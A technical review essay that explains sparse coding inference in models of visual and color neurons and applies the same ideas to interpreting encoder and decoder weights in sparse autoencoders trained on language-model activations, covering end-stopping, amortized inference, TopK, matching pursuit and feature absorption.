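Paiton and colleagues measured how common the curvature is in networks trained on 256-pixel natural images. They chose 100 units at random and examined 600 planes for each. Every plane contained the unit's own weight vector, which in the LCA is its dictionary element. In half of the planes, the second direction came from another unit's element, and in the other half it was random. They tested 900 images in each plane, or 54 million for each dictionary size.

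In each plane, Paiton and colleagues traced the contour at half the maximum response, fitted a second-order polynomial to it, and used the coefficient of the squared term as the measure of curvature. They also measured how the response changed along a line perpendicular to the unit's element. Both measures are zero for a linear-nonlinear neuron.

The contours curved outward in nearly all of the planes that involved another unit's element. Curvature was lower for random directions and higher for larger dictionaries. The networks had 512, 1,024 and 2,560 units, so the largest had ten units per pixel. The team measured the contour on one side of the unit's element and mirrored it onto the other, so their figures can't show whether a contour bends on one side only. Sparse inference and normalization might differ in this respect.

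The LCA's sharper orientation tuning is consistent with this geometry. Paiton and colleagues measured tuning by testing each unit with full-field gratings at its best stripe width, using 16 orientations and eight phases. They summarized the responses by circular variance, which is 0 if a unit responds to only one orientation and 1 if it responds equally to all. LCA units were more sharply tuned than units in the linear and sigmoid networks, regardless of preferred stripe width. Enlarging the LCA's dictionary also sharpened tuning, but much less than switching from the other networks to the LCA did.

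The three networks had learned different weights, which could explain part of the difference in their grating tuning. Gratings are also an incomplete test. A very elongated linear filter can be narrowly tuned to orientation yet respond as much to a strong pattern with no orientation as to a weaker grating at its best orientation.

For natural images, Paiton and colleagues removed the first problem by giving a linear network the same weights as the LCA. For each unit, they selected the images that evoked at least half of its maximum response. LCA units had fewer such images than linear units, and the number fell further as the dictionary grew. The images selected for LCA units also lay at a smaller angle to the unit's element. The team calculated this angle only where the element was strong, so the result concerns the match within the field, not the surround.

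The linear network had no threshold, and a threshold alone would have removed some of the weaker images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition. It still shows that a competing unit's strongest responses can be a better guide to its dictionary element than a linear unit's.

The selected images can resemble the element even though competition tilts the effective filter away from it, because the filter describes how the response changes near one image, while the selected images are ones that produce a high response. In the four-pixel example, both units are active at (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5). Changing the image along the effective filter, the direction that raises the short unit's response fastest, darkens the ends and brightens the middle until the image reaches about (0.03, 1.47, 1.47, 0.03). The long unit then becomes inactive, the filter becomes the element itself, and further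 changes brighten only the middle, so the image comes to resemble the element.

Paiton and colleagues predicted the same path for adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image to change a network's output. Raising an LCA unit's response moves the image toward the unit's element and then along it, while raising a linear-nonlinear unit's response only adds that unit's filter to the image. In one example, they placed a classifier on top of an LCA layer and altered a handwritten 1 until the classifier labeled it a 3 with 90 percent confidence. The altered image resembled a 3, but the alterations to small photographs did not clearly resemble the target category.

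Experiments have found curved iso-response surfaces in real neurons too. Paiton and colleagues cite recordings from the salamander retina, where ganglion cells selective for even contrast across their receptive fields tended to have outward curvature, while cells without this selectivity did not. They also cite work on color responses in macaque V1. But they note that a feedforward network with two layers of ordinary output curves can also produce curved surfaces. Curvature in a neuron's iso-response surface therefore rules out a single fixed filter but does not show that the neuron competes with its neighbors.

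### A code for color

Most dictionary elements have hundreds of pixels, which makes their geometry hard to see. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) applied sparse coding to single pixels, each described by the responses of the eye's three cone types. Their data came from 503 natural images with more than 225 million pixels. They rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction and trained a nonnegative LCA.

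With six elements, the network learned one direction each for red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The first four match the "unique hues", which people describe as containing no other color. Because these four lie roughly in a plane, Belsten and colleagues could plot how each unit responds to every hue.

If the units are treated as simple rectified filters, which take each unit's feedforward drive and set negative values to zero, their tuning curves all have the same shape, shifted to different hues. After inference, the curves differ in width, and those for red and blue are broader than those for green and yellow. Human observers in an earlier experiment likewise used "red" and "blue" to describe a wider range of hues.

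The spacing of the elements explains the unequal widths. Suppose a unit's nearest neighbor in the plane lies δ degrees away, λ is close to zero, and an image of length 1 turns θ degrees from the unit's element toward the neighbor. While both units are active, the unit responds at

a = sin(δ − θ) / sin δ

| Angle to neighbor | Overlap | Response at 0° | Response at 30° | Angle where response reaches zero |
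|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 60° |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 90° |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1 | 1.15 | 120° |

A rectified filter gives the values in the middle row regardless of its neighbors. Under sparse coding inference, a close neighbor narrows a unit's tuning and a distant one broadens it. The green and yellow units are close together in the learned code and inhibit each other. The red and blue units have a negative overlap, so they excite each other and both respond to hues in the wide gap between them.

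The last row also shows that a unit's optimal stimulus can differ from its element. With a neighbor 120 degrees away, the unit responds most strongly to an image 30 degrees from its element. It also responds to images between 90 and 120 degrees from its element, even though its feedforward drive there is negative. Belsten and colleagues observed this effect in their network, where some units help represent colors that have a negative match with their elements.

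The overlap of two elements doesn't predict whether their units respond together. The red and green elements have a strongly negative overlap, so their units excite each other directly. Yet in a sample of 10,000 colors, the two units were never active together, and the same was true of the other opponent pairs, blue and yellow, and black and white. Belsten and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty. Two nearly opposite elements mostly cancel, so using both takes high total activity, which the penalty discourages. If two elements were 170 degrees apart, reproducing a color midway between them would take a total activity of 11.5. Two elements, one 45 degrees to each side of that color, would need only 1.4.

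Someone who recorded from a red and a green unit would find that they never respond to the same color, and might conclude that they inhibit each other through a direct connection. But with the rectified filters, some colors activate both red and green, and some activate both blue and yellow. Raising the threshold wouldn't be a good way to prevent this overlap, because more colors would then activate only one unit and become impossible to tell apart.

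The model shows how inference changes a unit's tuning, but it isn't a model of V1 neurons and leaves out the spatial arrangement of colors. Searches for single neurons tuned to the unique hues have been largely inconclusive, and Belsten and colleagues suggest that populations of neurons might represent these hues instead. But they also cite recent recordings from fruit flies, in which hue-selective neurons have curved iso-response contours that may come from a similar recurrent code.

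### When the map matches the element

There is also evidence that simple mapping works well. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) mapped some of their trained units with single-pixel spots. They found that the maps closely resembled the units' dictionary elements, and they attributed the main remaining difference to the greater selectivity that sparse coding produces. Zhu and Rozell also reported that sparse-dot mapping supported this match, but they did not show the results.

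In the talk *Gabor limits and hyper-selectivity in the tuning of V1 neurons*, Field and Vilankar (2017) described simulations with four times as many elements as needed. The receptive field measured with spots or gratings typically differed from the unit's optimal stimulus by an angle of 40 degrees in image space.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. An angle of 40 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.77, whereas unrelated patterns with hundreds of pixels usually lie close to 90 degrees apart. Two patterns 40 degrees apart can therefore look alike, and Olshausen and Field reported no angles. They also compared the map with the element, while Field and Vilankar compared it with the optimal stimulus, which may be a different pattern. Finally, Olshausen and Field's dictionary had only 192 elements for 256 pixels, so its units probably competed less. This last point doesn't apply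 to Zhu and Rozell's network, which was also four times overcomplete. Published angles for its units would help settle the question.

A unit's measured map should match its dictionary element if the stimulus activates only that unit, because the effective filter is then exactly the element. The match is also close if the other active elements are nearly perpendicular to it. Small spots on a blank screen often come close to these conditions because they contain little for other units to represent. Natural images and dense noise activate many overlapping units at once, so the filter tilts further from the element, especially in a large dictionary.

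Even mapping with spots can fail if the dictionary contains elements that resemble a spot. Suppose we add four one-pixel elements to the four-pixel dictionary, one for each pixel. The short unit still responds at 1.31 to a bar on pixels 2 and 3, and the new units stay silent. But a spot on pixel 2 now activates that pixel's unit at 0.90, which inhibits the short unit by 0.64 and leaves its state at 0.07, below the threshold. The short unit doesn't respond to any single spot, so its map is blank even though its element hasn't changed.

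Even without competition, the threshold λ causes a milder error. A faint spot on a weak part of the element may not bring the unit above λ, so the map loses the element's edges. Brighter spots reduce this error, but the map in the example stays blank because the single-pixel unit's response grows along with the short unit's drive.

An experimenter could look for the tilt by mapping a neuron with faint spots, first on a blank screen and then on a steady pattern. On the background (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5), a spot that brightens pixel 1 by 0.1 lowers the short unit's response by 0.07, though the same spot has no effect on the unit when shown alone. A linear-nonlinear neuron's map would have the same shape on both backgrounds. Broad normalization would change the map by tilting every neuron's filter away from the background as a whole. Sparse inference should instead add inhibitory regions that follow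 the elements of the particular units the background activates, so these regions should differ from one background to another.

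## Reading features from encoder or decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists have to infer what a neuron represents from its responses, while researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight. But in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), reading the weights isn't enough to tell what a unit represents, because each unit has both encoder and decoder weights, and these often point in different directions.

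The input x to an SAE is usually a list of activations from one layer of a language model, recorded while the model processes a token (a word or part of one). Language models appear to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. An SAE tries to undo it by describing each input with a few units out of many thousands. In the basic form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, the two steps are

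aᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

reconstruction = Σ aᵢφᵢ + d

The encoder weights wᵢ and the bias cᵢ determine when unit i fires and how strongly. The decoder weights φᵢ are the unit's dictionary element, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The term d is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these together to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, averaged over many inputs.

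### One pass in place of competition

An SAE has almost the same objective as sparse coding, but sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each input, while an SAE computes them in one pass. Statisticians call the one-pass method amortized inference, because the work is done in training and each later input needs little computation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE in these terms, and notes that the SAE's code can differ from the best sparse code for the same dictionary.

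*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2026) shows that each common encoder amounts to a single thresholding step from classical sparse coding. A penalty on total activity gives ReLU, the rectified curve above. A penalty on the number of active units gives JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a threshold and the full value above it. A fixed limit of k active units gives TopK, which keeps the k largest values.

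If the encoder weights equaled the decoder weights, each unit's activation in a ReLU encoder would be its feedforward drive minus a threshold. Other units would not inhibit it, so it would show no end-stopping. For the encoder to imitate competition between units, training has to build the effect of competing units into each unit's encoder weights.

This works well for the four-pixel dictionary if the encoder gives the short unit the weights (−0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71) and the long unit (1, 0, 0, 1), each with a bias of −0.1. These weights are the units' effective filters under sparse inference when both are active.

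| Pixels covered by the bar | Short unit, inference | Short unit, one pass | Long unit, inference | Long unit, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The one-pass encoder reproduces end-stopping almost exactly, but its negative end weights also make dark ends increase the response, as they would in a linear-nonlinear neuron. If pixels 1 and 4 are dark (−1) and the middle two are light, the short unit's response is 2.73 with the encoder and 1.31 with inference. Training an SAE would not penalize this error if the data never included dark ends.

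### Inputs that one filter gets wrong

The plaid dictionary contains a vertical grating V, a horizontal grating H and their combination P. No single filter is right for every input. Suppose the vertical unit's encoder is V − H with a bias of −0.1.

| Input | Vertical unit, inference | Vertical unit, one pass |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| V + 0.5H | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| V + H | 0 | 0 |
| V − H | 0.90 | 1.90 |

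The last input is a plaid with the horizontal grating's light and dark stripes swapped. The plaid element P doesn't match this input at all, so under inference no other active unit competes with the vertical unit, and it responds as it does to V alone. In the encoder, the reversed horizontal grating adds to the evidence for the vertical grating, which makes the response more than twice what it should be.

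Different weights would not solve the problem. If a unit's output rises with its weighted sum, the unit can respond equally to V and V − H only if H adds nothing to that sum. But then it must also respond equally to V and V + H.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, proved a general version of this limit. In their model, each feature is independently present or absent, and the input is the sum of the present features' elements plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's element overlaps another without being parallel to it, no single filter followed by an output curve can give, for every input, the exact probability that the feature is present. This is because the direction that raises the probability fastest changes with the input, while a filter has only one direction.

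The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK, where a unit's output also depends on the values of all the others.

The proof doesn't establish how large the errors are in practice. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the shortfall, usually called the amortization gap.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse inference with purely linear readouts. With a million possible concepts and 100 present at once, sparse inference needs about 920 dimensions to recover those present, while linear readouts need about 20,000. A typical language model layer has about 4,000 dimensions. The 20,000 figure doesn't apply directly to an SAE, because its threshold makes its readout nonlinear.

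### Keeping only the k largest units

TopK restores some competition between units. If the encoder and decoder weights are equal in the four-pixel dictionary and k is 1, the short unit has the larger drive when the bar covers pixels 2 and 3, but the long unit does once the bar reaches a third pixel. The short unit's responses to the four bars are therefore 0.71, 1.41, 0 and 0, so it is end-stopped without any negative weights.

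But TopK only selects units, and doesn't subtract what one unit has explained from another unit's drive. If k is 2, the full bar activates the short unit at 1.41 and the long unit at 2.0, and the middle pixels of the reconstruction are twice as bright as they should be. Units also compete for the k places whether or not their elements overlap. In this respect TopK is closer to normalization by a broad pool than to explaining away.

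*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the effect of the missing subtraction in one SAE. It compared the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that selects units and then recalculates their coefficients together. Their selections overlapped by about 82 percent. Recalculating the coefficients lowered the relative reconstruction error by 0.024 but cut the speed by a factor of 2.6. In that SAE, at least, the encoder was fairly good at choosing units, and part of its error came from the coefficients it gave them.

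Other encoders choose units one at a time. The matching pursuit SAE in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) picks the unit that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. David Chanin describes it in *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs* as a TopK SAE with equal encoder and decoder weights that selects its units in series. Given the full four-pixel bar, the matching pursuit encoder picks the long unit, which leaves no remainder, so the short unit stays inactive.

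An early choice in matching pursuit can still distort the code. For a bar on pixels 1 to 3, the algorithm gives the long unit a coefficient of 1.5 and then the short unit a coefficient of 0.35. Recalculating both coefficients together gives 1.0 and 0.71, much closer to the 0.94 and 0.65 from sparse inference.

### Whether better inference finds better features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder was the main problem by replacing it after training, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They kept each SAE's decoder weights and computed the coefficients with FISTA, an iterative algorithm for sparse inference. The recovered features barely improved, because many of the decoder directions were wrong. When FISTA used the true dictionary instead, predictions based on its coefficients were about 97 percent accurate, even for combinations of features absent from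 the training data.

The SAEs also failed when given more training data. Classical dictionary learning, which runs sparse inference during training, recovered 100 features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, but it too failed when the number of features reached several thousand. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, it beat a TopK SAE on all eight text classification tasks, averaging 95.8 percent accuracy against 94.6. A classifier that used the raw activations scored 95.6, so the practical advantage was small.

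Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck, not inference. Their swap shows that better inference can't fix a dictionary that has already been trained. It is weaker evidence about inference during training, when errors in the coefficients also distort the decoder updates.

Vafaii and colleagues tested this with BeFOND, which has no encoder and infers each code through repeated interactions between units. On artificial data, removing the interactions made the learned dictionary less accurate, and accuracy fell further as features overlapped more. With only the excitatory interactions, nearly every unit became active, and the model did not recover the features as well.

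They then trained BeFOND, with 524,288 units, on activations from Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers limited to one unit per task averaged 78.9 percent accuracy over 113 tasks with BeFOND and 77.4 percent with a strong one-pass SAE. The difference was larger on a test of whether changing a unit alters one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. BeFOND scored 0.827, and the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data scored 0.748.

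Iteration alone doesn't explain these gains, because another iterative method in the same comparison scored below the one-pass SAEs on both tests. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative encoders on language models as mixed. BeFOND also has a learning rule that compensates for rare features, which ordinary training learns slowly. It takes more compute to run because of its repeated steps.

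### Detection and representation

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early application of SAEs to a language model, let the encoder and decoder weights differ. It found that when units had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights were shifted in ways that reduced crosstalk, so that one feature was less likely to trigger the other's unit. The negative end weights in the four-pixel example also reduce crosstalk.

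Neel Nanda's replication of that work, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, compared the encoder and decoder weights of an SAE with 16,384 units, trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. The median cosine between a unit's encoder and decoder weights was 0.5, excluding units that almost never fired. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so the two sets of weights were clearly related but far from interchangeable.

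Nanda explains the difference by distinguishing a feature's detection direction from its representation direction. The encoder needs a direction that picks out the feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, while the decoder needs the direction the feature contributes. The two directions are the same if all features are perpendicular, which is impossible under superposition.

The effective filter under sparse inference differs from its element for the same reason. If an encoder were exactly this filter, a cosine of 0.5 between the encoder and decoder weights would mean the other active elements could reproduce three quarters of the element's power. This is only a rough guide, because a real encoder's weights are a compromise across many sets of active units.

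The units that Nanda excluded show the risk of reading either set of weights alone. About 60 percent of the SAE's units fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction, which suggests that the SAE had learned one feature thousands of times rather than the thousands of different features their varied decoder weights would imply. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction. A reader proposed that these units were gradually ceasing to fire, and that training had pushed them all toward the direction that activated them least often. If so, neither set of weights describes a feature for these units.

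Nanda also reported a bug that let the decoder weights drift from unit length, which may have affected the results. But later SAEs show a difference too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and about 0.55 in early layers. Values were considerably lower throughout Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B.

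### Feature absorption

A low cosine between encoder and decoder weights doesn't show why they differ. Crosstalk is one reason, and feature absorption is another. In Gemma Scope, researchers found a unit that appeared to fire on tokens starting with S, but not on a few, such as "short". A more specific unit for "short" fired instead, and its decoder weights included the "starts with S" direction.

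This closely resembles end-stopping. The general unit is like the unit for the short bar, and the specific unit like the one for the long bar. When the specific unit accounts for the whole input, the general unit does not activate, even though the pattern it represents is still present.

The plaid dictionary gives the arithmetic. Let V stand for "starts with S" and H for whatever else distinguishes the token "short", and suppose H never occurs without V. As with the gratings, a single unit for P describes V + H with less total activity than separate units for V and H, so the sparsity penalty favors a dictionary of V and P. With no penalty left to subtract, the weights that reconstruct both V and V + H exactly are:

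| Unit | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | V − H | V | 0.71 |
| Specific | 1.41H | (V + H)/1.41 | 0.71 |

The general unit's decoder shows the right feature, but its encoder misses that feature wherever H is present. The specific unit's encoder detects only what is special about "short", while its decoder also adds the general feature. A reader therefore needs the encoder weights to see that the general unit misses some cases, and the decoder weights to see that the specific unit supplies the missing feature.

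Researchers produced this pattern in a toy experiment by training an SAE with four units on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the general unit's encoder developed a gap and the specific unit's decoder absorbed the general feature's direction. Absorption was weaker if the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, but a higher sparsity penalty strengthened it.

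The researchers then tied the weights, forcing each unit's encoder and decoder to be the same, and absorption disappeared. A general unit whose decoder is V must now also detect V, so it fires on V + H. A specific unit can't keep the direction P without also firing on V alone, which makes the reconstruction worse. The best remaining solution is one unit per feature.

Tying also removed absorption when the data had ten features in nine dimensions, so that every feature overlapped slightly with the others. But the reconstruction was no longer perfect, because a tied encoder can't shift its weights to avoid crosstalk. The code is also less sparse, since "short" activates two units instead of one. These experiments did not test SAEs trained on real language models, where features overlap in less regular ways.

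Tying the encoder and decoder weights would do more harm in the four-pixel dictionary. Both units would respond to the full bar, the short one at 1.31 and the long one at 1.90, making the middle pixels almost twice as bright as they should be in the reconstruction. Tied weights therefore suit a dictionary whose elements barely overlap, and training with them would tend to reduce the overlap.

The sparsity objective causes absorption, so better inference alone would not remove it. If the dictionary contains V and P, full sparse inference also silences the general unit when the input is V + H. An untied encoder only lets a one-pass SAE do the same.

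Whether absorption counts as an error depends on the purpose. If the goal is a compact description of the input, "short" works as well as "starts with S" plus "the rest of short". But someone using a unit to monitor for deception needs it to fire on every case. If more specific units have absorbed some of those cases, the unit may stay inactive even when deception is present.

### The form of the encoder limits what it can find

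The choice of encoder also affects which features an SAE can learn to isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) defines a unit's receptive field as the set of inputs that make it fire. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a unit can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the rest of the data.

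The plaid shows why this is restrictive. Suppose a ReLU unit should fire on V + H but not on either grating alone. Its weighted sum for V + H equals its sum for V plus its sum for H, so at least one of these must be positive. A strong enough grating of that orientation will then also activate the unit. For example, a unit with encoder weights 2P and a bias of −1.5 responds to V + H at 1.33 and does not respond to V, but it also responds at 1.33 to a vertical grating with twice the contrast. Under sparse inference, the plaid unit does not respond to a vertical grating at any contrast.

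Hindupur and colleagues tested the restriction on artificial clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. They used F1 to score how well single units picked out a cluster. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU units reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but at most about 0.5 on one it could not.

TopK units have more flexible receptive fields because they compete with each other, but the number of active units, k, is the same for every input. In another test, each cluster varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other encoders used more units for clusters with more dimensions.

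Hindupur and colleagues designed the SpaDE encoder to avoid both limits. Each unit has a reference point, and units whose points lie closer to the input take a larger share of a fixed total activity. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. It can be written as a ReLU encoder whose weights and bias change with the set of active units, much as effective filters do under sparse inference. The tests used mutually exclusive concepts, so they don't show how SpaDE handles inputs that contain several concepts.

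The requirement that activity can't be negative also forces opposite features into separate units, just as Zhu and Rozell's network needed a second unit for the negative of each element. Zhu and colleagues removed this requirement by keeping the k values with the largest absolute values. One of their units responded positively to "man" and negatively to "woman", so the meaning of its decoder direction depends on the sign of its activity.

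### The case for each set of weights

The argument for reading the decoder is that a feature is whatever the unit contributes to the network's activations. The reconstruction is linear, so the unit contributes the same direction every time it fires. Nanda also expects the decoder to be closer to the true feature, since it doesn't have to compensate for interference.

This argument assumes that training found the right direction, which absorption and Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results both call into question. A unit can also detect a feature well but have a poor decoder direction. In the discussion of *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a reader pointed out that the SAEs detected features in artificial data impressively well, although their decoder directions were substantially misaligned. These SAEs had fewer units (4,096) than there were features, so some decoder directions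 may have had to cover several features.

The argument for reading the encoder is that it determines exactly when a unit fires. Units in a ReLU SAE do not interact during inference, so the encoder weights are a unit's effective filter for every input that activates it. But these weights can still mislead about which feature the unit represents. The short unit's encoder looks like a detector for a light center with dark ends, and that image does excite it strongly. In data without dark ends, though, the unit signals only a short light bar, and its negative weights reflect other units that could explain the same input.

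A more cautious position is that neither set of weights means much until someone has measured what activates the unit and what changes when it is removed. Researchers usually study only what activates it, by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model to summarize them. Liu and Deng object that such a summary doesn't show how the unit affects the model's computation.

One proposal is to interpret a sparse autoencoder's units from their weights. Comparing a unit's encoder weights with the vectors that the language model uses for input tokens gives the tokens most likely to activate the unit. Comparing its decoder weights with the vectors that the model uses to choose output tokens gives the tokens that the unit makes more likely. A unit passes a comparison if the top tokens from that comparison form a coherent group.

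In Llama-3.1-8B, the two comparisons identified different units. Many early-layer units had coherent input tokens, but almost none had coherent output tokens. Coherent input tokens became rare after the first third of the model, and by the final layer more than half of the units had coherent output tokens. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output tokens, the two comparisons gave similar results.

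Liu and Deng checked the decoder comparison by setting single units to zero while the model processed text. Zeroing a unit with coherent output tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Zeroing a comparable unit without coherent tokens changed the same score by about 0.1 or less. They note that this experiment can't validate the encoder comparison, because zeroing a unit removes only what its decoder adds.

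These results matter for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by strengthening or weakening a unit. The early Llama units are good candidates for detecting a token, but they may do little to make the model produce it. Units chosen by the texts that activate them could therefore work poorly for steering. Liu and Deng didn't test this directly, since they removed units rather than strengthening them.

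Comparing weights with tokens also misses some functions, because a unit can have a clear role even if neither its encoder nor its decoder weights match a recognizable group of tokens. Liu and Deng found units whose decoder weights strongly influenced attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens. Removing such a unit disturbed the next layer's attention far more than removing a comparable unit did.

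### Which weights answer which question

| Question | Where to look first | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs make the unit fire? | Encoder weights and bias | Negative weights that suppress rivals, and in TopK the values of other units |
| What does the unit add to the reconstruction? | Decoder weights | A direction that combines several features |
| What happens if the unit is removed or strengthened? | Decoder weights, then the model's output | Effects on attention that no token list shows |
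| How much does each feature contribute to this input? | Coefficients recalculated from the decoder weights | A poorly learned dictionary |
| Is the feature absent when the unit is silent? | Examples known to contain the feature | Absorption by more specific units |

For the last question, comparing the encoder and decoder weights can narrow the search. A researcher can rank inputs by how well they match the unit's decoder weights, then pick out the strong matches for which the unit doesn't fire. If another unit fires instead and has a similar decoder direction, it may have absorbed the feature, or it may represent a different, overlapping feature. The researcher can't tell which from the weights alone, and still has to check whether those inputs contain the feature.
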